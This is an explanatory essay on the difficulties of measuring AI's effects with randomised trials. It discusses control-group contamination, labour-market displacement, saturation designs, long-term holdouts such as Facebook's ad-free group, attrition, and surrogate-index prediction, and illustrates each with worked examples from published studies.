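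The 1986 baseline is another weak point, because Tsodikov and colleagues assume that diagnoses would have stayed at a constant rate without screening. If diagnoses would have risen anyway, some of the lead time in every group is not due to screening. In a related dispute, recounted in The Cancer Letter's *Estimating overdiagnosis is hard*, critics objected to lead-time models' assumptions about slow-growing cancers. That objection matters less here, because the estimate that used no model of the disease was 29%, in the middle of the range, though its confidence interval was wide (11% to 43%).

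The reanalysis makes it plausible that contamination hid a real benefit in PLCO, but only because the European trial had controls with little screening. Once AI adoption is high everywhere, there may be no trial whose controls rarely use AI.

### AI trials and their control groups

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on what language models add to human performance. The interviews covered 16 studies in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and software, and were reported in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), a project led by the research organisation RAND. Several interviewees described contamination as a particular problem for AI. One contrasted these studies with a drug trial, where controls who don't receive the drug are "probably not going to be able to acquire it". Controls in an AI trial can get the treatment just by opening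 another browser tab, much as PLCO's controls could get a test by asking a doctor.

Another interviewee pointed out that a control group always has some technology, and that programmers had automatic code completion before AI assistants. A trial's result therefore depends on what the controls can use. Some of the studies allowed ordinary internet searches, while others gave controls access to human experts or different software.

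Employers have sometimes ended the comparison themselves by giving the control group the tool. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed experiments with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, among 1,521 developers at Microsoft and 316 at Accenture. Microsoft had meant to keep its control group without Copilot for longer, but some teams asked for access because they were working on AI products, and the company lifted the restriction in April 2023. Accenture's experiment ran for its planned five months, and its control group got access in December 2023. A third, unnamed company never planned a permanent control group and gave Copilot to randomly chosen groups of developers at different times.

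Only ten controls at Microsoft and one at Accenture had used Copilot before the restrictions ended. To avoid contamination, the researchers also ran an analysis that stopped just before controls began adopting it in large numbers. But many developers who had been offered Copilot were slow to take it up, so the gap in use between the groups was still small. At Microsoft, being offered Copilot raised the number of pull requests by an estimated 3.9% (standard error 3.8). Rescaling for actual use turned this into 22.2% (standard error 22.0), which implies an average gap in use of about 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the rescaled estimate runs from about −21% to +65%.

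These estimates describe the developers who took up the offer. Accenture's managers encouraged their staff to use Copilot, while Microsoft only sent an email, so Microsoft's users may have been the people who expected to gain most. Losing the controls early also made it harder to study experienced users. A comparison of developers before and after adoption suggests that Copilot increased pull requests by 2% in the first three months and by 11% after that, but the randomised comparison is too imprecise to confirm this.

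### One company's agent against another's

A company can withhold its own agent from a control group, but not its rivals' agents. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway, and everyone could have used other tools such as ChatGPT, which had been public for nearly a year when the study began.

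Workers assigned to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the control group. The researchers estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week. This estimate assumes that only regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users did too. Both figures measure what Copilot added to the AI workers already had. They probably had only modest access to other AI in 2023 and 2024, and would have much more today.

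Suppose a person scores 40 on some measure of welfare without AI, 57 with a rival's agent and 60 with the agent on trial. If nobody in the control group uses the rival's agent, the trial shows a gain of 20 points. If everyone does, it shows a gain of 3. As in METR's comparison of two Anthropic models, the smaller figure shows only how much better one product is than the other. If two agents were equally good and everyone in each one's control group used the other, both would appear to have no effect, even if their users would be far worse off without either.

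Rescaling can overstate the effect here. If the product's effect is 3 points compared with the rival's agent and 20 points compared with no AI, and 80% of the holdout use the rival's agent, the measured difference is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 points. A researcher who treats the two products as identical would calculate a 20% gap in use between the groups and divide 6.4 by 0.2, which gives 32 points instead of 20. A correct calculation requires the rival's effect compared with no AI, and measuring that would take another holdout, whose members could also use AI elsewhere.

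### How often people use AI when nobody is watching

Evidence from online research suggests that contamination may be rare in short studies. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and worked on Prolific, a website where people complete surveys and experiments for pay. They matched the times of the messages to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

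Workers had used ChatGPT for 1.00% of submissions, with no detectable increase over the period. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Those 21 people had about 217 assisted submissions each, compared with about seven for everybody else.

A rate of 1% helps a researcher who wants unaided controls for a short online task, though the rate can be much higher on particular tasks. Earlier studies, which relied on self-reports or detection software, estimated rates of up to 35%. The 1% figure could be too low, because 76.5% of the workers regularly used other AI services whose histories the researchers did not have. However, it could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT.

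The 1% figure is much less informative about a trial that lasts for months. The researchers included only tasks of up to two hours, and found AI help more often in the longer ones. Someone answering a survey for a few pounds may have little reason to consult a chatbot, and can still use one for everything else that day. Someone in the control group of a long trial would have to give up AI for their job, their correspondence and their children's homework. The figure also doesn't measure how often people break a ban on AI, because the researchers usually did not know whether a study allowed it.

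### Monitoring, blocking and amnesty

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested several ways to keep the control group from using AI, including monitoring their use, blocking AI sites and letting people admit violations without penalty. The interviews do not show how well any of these work.

Monitoring is valuable because rescaling requires a good estimate of the gap, and people's reports may not provide one. When Sehgal and colleagues asked Prolific workers directly, 11% said they had used AI for a study. In a follow-up, 63% of respondents from the same survey said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it for a study, as in the donated histories, the true figure would be at least 43%, far above the reported 11%, though the two samples are not identical.

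Logs also leave gaps. Of 2,884 people eligible to donate their ChatGPT histories, only 767 completed the study and donated them. A trial that requires such records will lose people who value their privacy, and a log from one service does not record what someone did on another.

Some practitioners would also remove controls who break the rules, which can bias the estimate more than the violations do. Suppose AI adds 10 points to everyone's score. Without it, 80% of people would score 60 and the other 20% would score 30. The treated group averages 64. If the weaker 20% of the controls secretly use AI, the control group averages 56 and the measured effect is 8. Removing them raises the control average to 60 and cuts the measured effect to 4. Keeping them and dividing 8 by 0.8, the difference between the groups in the share using AI, gives the correct effect of 10.

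*Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* describes an early trial of PSA screening in Quebec whose result depended on how the researchers grouped the men. The trial reported 62% fewer prostate cancer deaths when they grouped men by whether they had actually been screened, but no statistically significant effect when they grouped them by random assignment.

Blocking AI is more promising in a laboratory, where researchers can hand out restricted laptops and filter the network for an afternoon. In a trial lasting several months, the control group can also get AI help through phones, work computers and colleagues. A browser extension like the one Stanford researchers used to block ChatGPT makes cheating harder, but it can't cover every device. A stricter block might disable a search engine because of the AI summaries above its results. The control group would then lose ordinary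 search too, and the trial would overstate what AI adds. Stricter blocking will probably also drive away more of the people who were reluctant to join METR's experiments.

An amnesty is easy to offer, but it only helps if people remember using AI and would otherwise hide it. Sehgal and colleagues tested something similar with a list experiment, in which workers say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a statement about AI shows how common AI use is without revealing any one person's answer. This method put AI use at 14%, compared with 11% without that protection, a difference that could be due to chance. If fear of punishment were the main reason for under-reporting, the protected estimate should have been much higher. Many people may have forgotten using AI, or may not count a brief question to a chatbot as help.

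Controls may need a positive reason to comply, and several of the practitioners favoured incentives over detection alone. Workers on Prolific had almost no such reason. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 cases in which workers had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban. Researchers made a decision on 60 of those cases and paid for all 60.

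## Job-search help in France and AI-written applications: when helping some costs others

A treatment can affect people in the control group who never use it, and an ordinary trial cannot detect these spillovers. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a French experiment that could detect them because it included labour markets where nobody received the treatment.

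The treatment was intensive job-search help for people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had been unemployed or underemployed for about six months or more. A private agency gave each participant a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies. The government paid the agency up to €1,600–2,100 per participant, depending on the agency's bid. It paid 25% of this on enrolment, 40% when the participant signed a contract for a job of at least six months, and 35% if they were still employed six months later.

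This is close to paying an AI agent's developer by results, except that the French contract had no baseline, so an agency earned the same fee for a client who would have found the job alone. The agency also lost nothing if its client took a job that another unemployed graduate would otherwise have had.

### Two stages of randomisation

The researchers treated the areas covered by 235 public employment offices as separate labour markets and sorted them into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the five areas saturations of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They then randomly chose that share of the eligible job seekers in each area, and the agency offered them its help. Everyone else, and anyone who turned the offer down, kept the ordinary public service.

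Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2015), in *Designing Experiments to Measure Spillover Effects*, explain why both stages are necessary. If researchers randomise only individuals within areas, every control lives among treated people, and any spillover biases the comparison. If they randomise only whole areas, they can measure the total effect of treating everyone, but not the effect on people left out, because no area contains both treated and untreated people.

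In the French experiment, let d be 1 for a person offered the help and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of eligible job seekers in that person's area who were offered it. The 0% areas give Y(0,0), the 100% areas give Y(1,1), and the areas in between give both Y(0,p) and Y(1,p). The table covers the 11,806 people surveyed who did not report having a job at the start. The outcome is whether they had a permanent contract or one of at least six months, which counts as a long-term job, eight months later. In the 0% areas, 37.6% did. Effects are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

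| Share offered help, p | Individual effect, Y(1,p) − Y(0,p) | Spillover, Y(0,p) − Y(0,0) | Total effect, Y(1,p) − Y(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +2.4 (2.1) | −1.2 (1.5) | +1.2 |
| 50% | −0.5 (2.2) | −2.6 (1.8) | −3.1 |
| 75% | +3.9 (2.8) | −3.9 (2.5) | 0.0 |
| 100% | no untreated people | no untreated people | +2.0 (1.4) |
| All areas above 0% | +2.5 (1.2) | −2.1 (1.3) | +0.3 (1.1) |

The rows for single saturations are too imprecise to interpret alone, so the main result is in the last row. People offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than untreated people in the same area. But those untreated people were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas where nobody got help, an effect economists call displacement. Almost all of the measured gain came from worse outcomes among the untreated.

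The displacement estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The researchers' theory also predicted that displacement would grow with saturation, but they could not show that it did. The total effect is more favourable for fixed-term contracts of at least six months. The share of people with such a contract was 2.5 percentage points higher in the 100% areas than in the 0% areas, with a standard error of 1.0. Fixed-term contracts were the cheapest way for an agency to earn its fee, but they did the unemployed less good than permanent ones. J-PAL, a research network that summarised the experiment, reports no increase in permanent contracts.

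### Weak labour markets

Displacement was largest where jobs were scarce. Unemployment averaged 11.0% in high-unemployment areas during the recession that began in 2008, compared with 8.2% in the rest of the sample. In those areas during the recession, people offered help were 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than their untreated neighbours. Those neighbours were 7.7 points less likely to have one than people in comparable areas without the programme. In the rest of the sample, the two differences were 1.5 and −0.9 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

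An ordinary trial would therefore have found that the programme worked best in weak markets, although its total effect there was about −1 point. The researchers had used a model of job search to predict large displacement in weak markets. When firms want few workers, a person helped to search faster mostly gets a job that someone else would have taken, but when firms are short of applicants, faster search fills vacancies that would have stayed open and fewer people lose out.

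The model did not predict the difference between men and women. Displacement was 4.3 points among men and 1.0 among women, and the figure for women is not statistically significant. The researchers had no solid explanation for the difference, which is a reason for some caution about the overall pattern.

After 12 months, both the gain and the loss had disappeared. The help had let some people find jobs a few months sooner and had probably delayed others.

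### Counting the jobs

Of the jobless people offered help, 43% accepted it, so the effect on those who took part was larger than the average effect on everyone offered it. Participants were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than untreated people in the same areas, and 3.6 points more likely than they would have been in an area without the programme. These figures assume that participants would have suffered as much displacement as everyone else if they had not taken part.

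For every 1,000 participants, the programme led to 36 more of them having long-term jobs after eight months. But there were also about 2,300 non-participants in the same areas, and their chance of having a long-term job fell by 2.1 percentage points, a loss of 48 jobs. The researchers warn against taking the net loss of 12 seriously, because zero is well within the margin of error. Without the 0% areas, the estimated gain would have been 57 jobs. The programme cost €585 more per participant than the ordinary service, so €100,000 would have appeared to buy 9.7 jobs, each about four months early, although the net gain may have been zero.

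Some of the losses fell on job seekers outside the study. On average, eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers looking for the same kinds of work. Because 43% of those offered help took it up, only about 8% of these young job seekers used it even where every eligible graduate was offered it. Increasing the share of eligible graduates offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers offered it by less than 10 points, which may be why the experiment could not detect displacement growing as more graduates were offered help. The French results cannot show what happens when nearly every competitor has help, which is the case that matters for AI.

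### When no market is untreated

Without the 0% areas, the researchers would still have seen that untreated people did 2.7 points worse at 75% saturation than at 25%, but not how much the untreated had already lost at 25%. Researchers can measure Y(0,0) directly only in places where nobody is treated.

A nationwide AI service leaves few places without it for comparison. A company could delay a new product in randomly chosen towns, but general-purpose chatbots are already available in all of them. The French experiment could reasonably treat each area as a separate job market, because only 17% of the eligible young people who found work had to move for it, but remote work weakens the boundaries between areas.

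Researchers could still raise saturation in some places. For example, they could choose towns where 60% of people use AI and raise use to 95% in a random half of them by providing free subscriptions and training. The experiment would show whether the further spread of AI helps or harms people who remain without it. It would also show whether the average resident gains from the increase, which a government needs to know when considering a subsidy for the remaining non-users.

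It would not show how the same people would have fared at 0%. Baird and colleagues note that a saturation design can estimate the untreated outcome even without untreated clusters. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how outcomes change between the lowest saturation in the data and zero. The French experiment allows a small test of the simplest assumption, a straight line. For all long-term jobs, a line through the spillovers at 25%, 50% and 75% gives +0.1 points at 0%, where the spillover is zero by definition. For fixed-term contracts alone, the spillovers were −1.5, −1.4 and −0.6 points, and the line gives −2.1. That error is as large as the displacement the experiment was designed to detect, although chance could account for much of it.

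Projecting from 60% to zero is harder because the distance is greater. If the average outcome of non-users has a standard error of 2 points in each set of towns, extending a straight line through the 95% and 60% results gives an estimate at zero with a standard error of 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 13 points either way, even if the true relationship is a straight line.

The relationship may well be a curve. In the imaginary market for job applicants, where non-users' chances fall gently as AI spreads, assuming a straight line gives a baseline of 46% instead of 50%. This makes the total effect on users at 95% saturation appear to be 4.6 points when it is really 0.8.

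Thresholds are a worse problem. Baird and colleagues give the example of treatments for parasitic worms, which may fail below a certain level of coverage, because people quickly reinfect one another, and succeed at any level above it. Hiring could have a similar threshold. Suppose employers stop reading cover letters once about 40% of applicants use AI to write them, and this lowers non-users' chances by 15 points. Non-users' chances would then be the same whether 60% or 95% of applicants used AI. A researcher with data only from that range would find no spillover, extend the flat line back to zero AI use, and miss the entire loss.

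### A grammar checker for half a million job seekers

Experiments with AI in hiring have mostly measured its effect on individual job seekers. In June and July 2021, a large online labour market randomly gave half of its 480,948 new job seekers a writing tool while they filled in their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The tool, which predates ChatGPT, underlined mistakes and suggested improvements to wording and style, but did not write the text for them.

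*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports that treated job seekers were 8% more likely than controls to find work on the site (confidence interval 3% to 13%). They didn't send more applications or ask for higher wages, so the difference seems to come from how employers responded to better-written résumés.

The researchers wanted to know why employers care about writing. Good writing may help an employer see what an applicant can do. Or it may be a signal of ability, because able people produce it more easily. If it is a signal, a tool that fixes everyone's writing would hide useful information, and employers should end up disappointed with their hires. But employers gave treated and control workers almost the same average rating, about 8.84 out of ten. The researchers calculate that they would probably have detected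 a difference if the extra people hired had been 0.2 standard deviations worse than the others.

In the notation used here, the 8% is a gap between Y(1,p) and Y(0,p), and van Inwegen and colleagues say they cannot measure how many jobs the treated took from others. They expect the effect to be small because newcomers compete with many established workers. But spreading a loss over more people reduces each person's share without reducing the total, as the French count of 2,300 non-participants illustrates. If 108 treated newcomers find work for every 100 controls, the experiment is equally consistent with the extra eight jobs being new and with all eight having come from established workers.

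### When every applicant can write a good proposal

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happens when such help is available to everyone. Their data come from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on the proposal.

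Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored proposals took more effort, and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

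To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert modeled the freelance market as it was before language models. Each freelancer has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Abler freelancers find this effort easier, so they put in more, and employers can use proposals to guess at ability. In the estimated model, the correlation between effort and ability is 0.55. The researchers then removed the proposals, leaving employers with only prices and profiles. Profiles account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

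In this simulated market, employers hire freelancers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to win on price alone. Average wages fall by 5% and freelancers' overall gains from the market by 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Employers are better off by less than 1%, because lower wages make up for weaker hires.

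Most studies of AI observe a society with AI and have to estimate one without it. Galdin and Silbert instead had records from before language models and simulated a market in which everyone has them. Their result covers only the loss of the signal, because they deliberately held everything else fixed, including what freelancers can produce. It also assumes that proposals become worthless and that employers don't replace them with anything. Employers who set short tests would recover some of the lost information, though the tests would take both sides time.

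The two studies appear to disagree about who gains. In van Inwegen and colleagues' experiment, the tool improved weak writers' résumés most. Among workers who found jobs, those offered the tool earned 8.4% more per hour than the control group, and employers were just as satisfied with them. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, less able freelancers gain at the expense of more able ones, and wages fall. One reason may be that a grammar checker leaves the applicant to decide what to say, while a language model can write the tailored argument that used to take effort.

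The number of people with help matters at least as much. Employers in the 2021 experiment saw aided and unaided résumés side by side, with no way to tell them apart and little reason to change how they read them. A trial of a modern chatbot at that scale could also have found more hires and satisfied employers, because employers only stop trusting the signal once enough applicants use the tool. Both results could therefore be correct, the 2021 one for an applicant who gets help before most others do and the other for a market where everybody has it.

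Both studies also have employers judge applications without using AI themselves. If an employer's agent ranked applications by how well they matched the advertisement, applicants' agents would learn to match it more closely, and the ranking would become a poor measure of ability. An agent that interviewed every applicant could restore the lost signal, as long as applicants did not use agents to answer. The spillover from applicants' AI use therefore depends on how employers use AI, which a single p for the whole market leaves out.

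### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

Because no labour market is left without AI, economists often compare occupations instead. The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses US records from the payroll company ADP and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

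The 19% compares one group's employment with another's, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused the difference. Even if AI caused all of it, the figure would not show how many jobs AI had destroyed or created. If each group's employment in November 2022 is set to 100, the exposed group is now at 89 and the less exposed group at 110. The table shows what effect AI would have had on each group under different assumptions about what both groups' employment would be without it.

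| Employment of both groups without AI | Effect of AI on exposed group | Effect of AI on less exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0% | +24% |
| 100 | −11% | +10% |
| 110 | −19% | 0% |
| 120 | −26% | −8% |

All four rows produce the same 19% gap. If AI raises or lowers employment by the same proportion in every occupation, for example by making the whole economy richer or by making firms everywhere more reluctant to hire, the comparison cancels that effect out. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6%, but this doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered it, because nobody knows what it would have been without AI. The rise is evidence against the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it that way.

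Displacement can also widen the gap without any loss of jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the exposed group to the other. The exposed group then employs 95 people, 9.5% fewer than the other group's 105, although all 200 still have work. Such moves may explain part of the gap in the ADP data, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

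The table also assumes that both groups would have grown equally without AI, which critics dispute. Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They concede that some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that others have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, although ChatGPT existed for only the last month of that year.

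The researchers' best evidence against such explanations is that older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. A fall in demand for software, for example, should hurt programmers of every age. But comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation cancels out any effect of AI that both share, just as comparing occupations does. If firms now give experienced programmers an AI agent instead of a junior colleague, older workers' employment may have held steady partly because firms hired fewer young people.

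## Facebook's group without advertising: what a holdout kept for years can show

AI may affect people's careers, savings and health in ways that take years to appear. A randomised comparison can measure such effects only if the holdout lasts that long, and most trials of AI assistance have lasted weeks or months. Facebook has kept a holdout, a group of users who see no advertising, since 2013.

When a person joins Facebook, the company runs their ID number through a scrambling formula that, in effect, assigns about 0.5% of users at random to a holdout group. These users see no ads in their newsfeed for as long as they use Facebook. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts the group at roughly 14.5 million people. Facebook's owner, Meta, keeps the group partly to find out whether heavier advertising is starting to put users off.

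Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to test whether ads make Facebook worth less to its users. In March and April 2022 they surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, of whom 13,436 came from the ad-free group, according to Brynjolfsson's *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025). Each person received one randomly chosen offer, between $5 and $100, to deactivate their account for a month. Participants knew that Meta would later actually make the offer to some of those who accepted, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Someone who wanted at least $40 could miss a chance at $50 by refusing it, or get an offer they didn't want by accepting $30.

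The researchers estimated valuations from how the share of users who refused fell as the offers rose, so nobody had to name a price. They fitted a curve in which the log-odds of refusing are a + b × ln(offer). Half of users refuse when this expression equals zero, so the median valuation is exp(−a/b).

The median value users placed on Facebook was $31.95 a month in the ad-free group and $31.04 among those who saw ads. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from a $3.06 decrease in value to a $1.25 increase. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, about a tenth of the service's value. A large effect on the median user is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the research, and the company has a financial interest in the answer.

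Users who saw ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Valuations could have fallen by the same percentage, since 9.4% of $31.95 is $3.00, which is just inside the confidence interval.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the difference between the groups. Meta emailed real offers to 381 people who had said they would accept, but only 170 did, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the full month. Some probably missed the email, while others may have underestimated how much they would want in return. If both groups underestimated by the same amount, the error cancels out when they are compared.

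The holdout can last because its members give up little they would miss, and the software can leave out the ads without any effort from them. At Meta's worldwide average of $3.18 per user per month in early 2022, 14.5 million users would bring in about $550 million a year, but Meta probably loses less than that because advertisers can bid to reach other users instead. A holdout from AI agents would be much harder to keep, because its members would have to give up something useful and could get a substitute from a rival company.

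### What the ad-free group cannot show

Members of the ad-free group live in a society where 99.5% of Facebook users see ads. With advertising as the treatment, comparing users who see ads with those who don't means comparing Y(1,0.995) with Y(0,0.995). This gives the effect of ads on an individual, but as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show what would happen if everyone stopped seeing ads.

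Advertising could change prices and the range of products on sale, and people in the ad-free group shop in the same markets as everyone else. The researchers cite evidence that when digital advertising became less effective in the United States, markets became more concentrated and prices rose. If so, ads benefit users in a way that no comparison within Facebook can measure. The comparison also leaves out the profits and losses of the firms that advertise.

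The ad-free group also shares the rest of the service with everyone else. Its members read posts by businesses that might not use Facebook if they couldn't advertise there, and other users' ads pay for the staff and computers. If Facebook dropped all advertising and charged each user $3.18 a month to replace the revenue, a typical user would end up $2.28 a month worse off, going by the difference in medians. The holdout would have shown only the $0.90 that the user gained from the absence of ads.

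The survey also leaves out people who had quit Facebook, because it included only active users. If ads drove away the people who disliked them most, the remaining users would seem more content with ads than the original group was. The researchers argue against this by comparing how long users had been on Facebook. The median was over 11 years in both groups, with a difference of 11 days. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the median would also stay the same if ads had driven away a tenth of the users from every joining year. A more direct check would be to count how many of the people originally assigned to each group were still active.

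### Attrition over five and ten years

Facebook's holdout stays large because new users keep joining it. A study that recruits its members only once loses people steadily. If 2% of the remaining members leave each month, about 30% (0.98⁶⁰) are left after five years.

| Monthly loss | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| 1% | 89% | 55% | 30% |
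| 2% | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

If the group loses 2% of its members each month, a researcher who wants 2,000 people after ten years must start with about 22,600. Recruiting replacements helps less than it does at Facebook, because someone who joined last year has no ten-year outcome and most adult recruits would already have used AI.

The results are also biased if the people who need AI most leave the holdout first. Suppose that half of a population score 40 on a measure of welfare without AI and 60 with it, while the other half score 60 and 64. The true average gain is 12 points. Everyone in the treated group stays, but the first half leave the holdout at 3% a month and the second half at 1%. The measured gain is then 10.8 points after one year, 6.5 after five and 3.6 after ten. The benefit of AI appears to shrink only because the mix of people in the holdout has changed.

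Official records can help researchers track people who stop answering surveys. In the Californian job-training experiment described below, researchers used unemployment insurance records to follow participants' work and earnings for nine years. Such records would also cover people who left an AI holdout, but many of them would have left to use AI, which would contaminate the comparison. Researchers can calculate bounds on the bias from unequal attrition, but the bounds usually widen as more people leave.

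### The pressure to end a holdout

A holdout becomes harder to keep if the treatment works. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on such platforms last between three days and three months. Teams usually end ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large, good or bad, so those that continue tend to have more modest effects. If AI developers did the same, long-run evidence would be scarcest for the agents that help people most.

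Part of this pressure is commercial. Microsoft gave Copilot to its control group early because teams asked for it, and a company that withholds a popular agent loses sales for as long as the holdout lasts. Researchers also have to justify keeping an agent from people it could help find work or manage an illness, and each year of good results makes that harder to justify.

Paying people enough to stay in a holdout could be very expensive. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI. If people earning $5,000 a month had to be paid that share to go without it, keeping 1,000 of them in a holdout for ten years would cost $174 million.

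The AI would also change many times before researchers could measure a ten-year outcome. Since early 2025, METR's experiments have moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem on platforms, where engineers keep updating the feature being tested during a long experiment, so the result reflects the whole sequence of versions.

Suppose an agent adds $200 a year to a user's savings for five years and, after improvements, $1,000 a year for the next five. A ten-year holdout would measure a gain of $6,000, which is the right figure for paying the developer for the whole decade. But a new user who started with the improved agent would gain $10,000 over ten years, even if the agent never improved again.

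### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

To avoid waiting ten years, researchers can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as income after three months when the outcome is income after ten years. Sigerson and colleagues report that online platforms often struggle to find a better surrogate than this. An analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix found that two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data in 95% of cases.

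Two months is still short, and some effects reverse later. Facebook once weakened its filtering of clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare but acknowledged that there was little systematic public evidence.

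A company deciding whether to launch a feature mainly needs to know whether the effect is good or bad, but setting a payment in proportion to the benefit also requires knowing how large the effect is. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, so a payment based on the early figure would have been almost three times as high as one based on the later figure.

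In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the later outcome. Their method uses an experiment that records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, and a second dataset of different people whose early and later outcomes are both known. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how the early outcomes predict the later one, then apply this relationship to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the treated and control groups' average predictions.

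The simplest version of the calculation is a weighted sum. Suppose that, in older data, each extra month of work in the first year goes with $3,000 more in earnings over ten years, and each extra point on a health score goes with $500 more. If an agent adds half a month of work and two health points in the first year, its predicted effect on ten-year earnings is 0.5 × $3,000 + 2 × $500 = $2,500.

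The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness**: within the experiment, treated people and controls are comparable once researchers allow for measured background traits. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy**: among people with the same background and early outcomes, knowing who received the treatment gives no further help in predicting the later outcome.
- **Comparability**: people with the same background and early outcomes have the same later outcomes, on average, in both sets of data.

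Surrogacy fails if the treatment works by a route that the early measurements miss. Smaller school classes, for example, might raise earnings through social skills that tests don't capture. It can also fail if some unmeasured trait affects both early and later outcomes. People with plenty of free time use a platform more both this week and next year, so a feature that raises use this week won't necessarily raise it next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the extreme case, the "surrogate paradox," in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

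Athey and colleagues show that the three assumptions cannot be tested with these two sets of data alone, so they tried the method on an experiment whose long-term result was already known.

### The test on California's job-training programme

GAIN was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. At its Riverside site, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

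Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later outcomes and tried to predict this result from the early ones, which were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early outcomes related to later ones, ignoring who had received the programme there. The table compares their predictions with those from a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

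| Quarters of data | Surrogate index (points) | Average effect so far (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The average effect over those six quarters was almost twice the nine-year result, because the programme's benefits later faded. If Riverside had given the programme to its control group after 18 months, researchers would have had no later comparison to show the fading.

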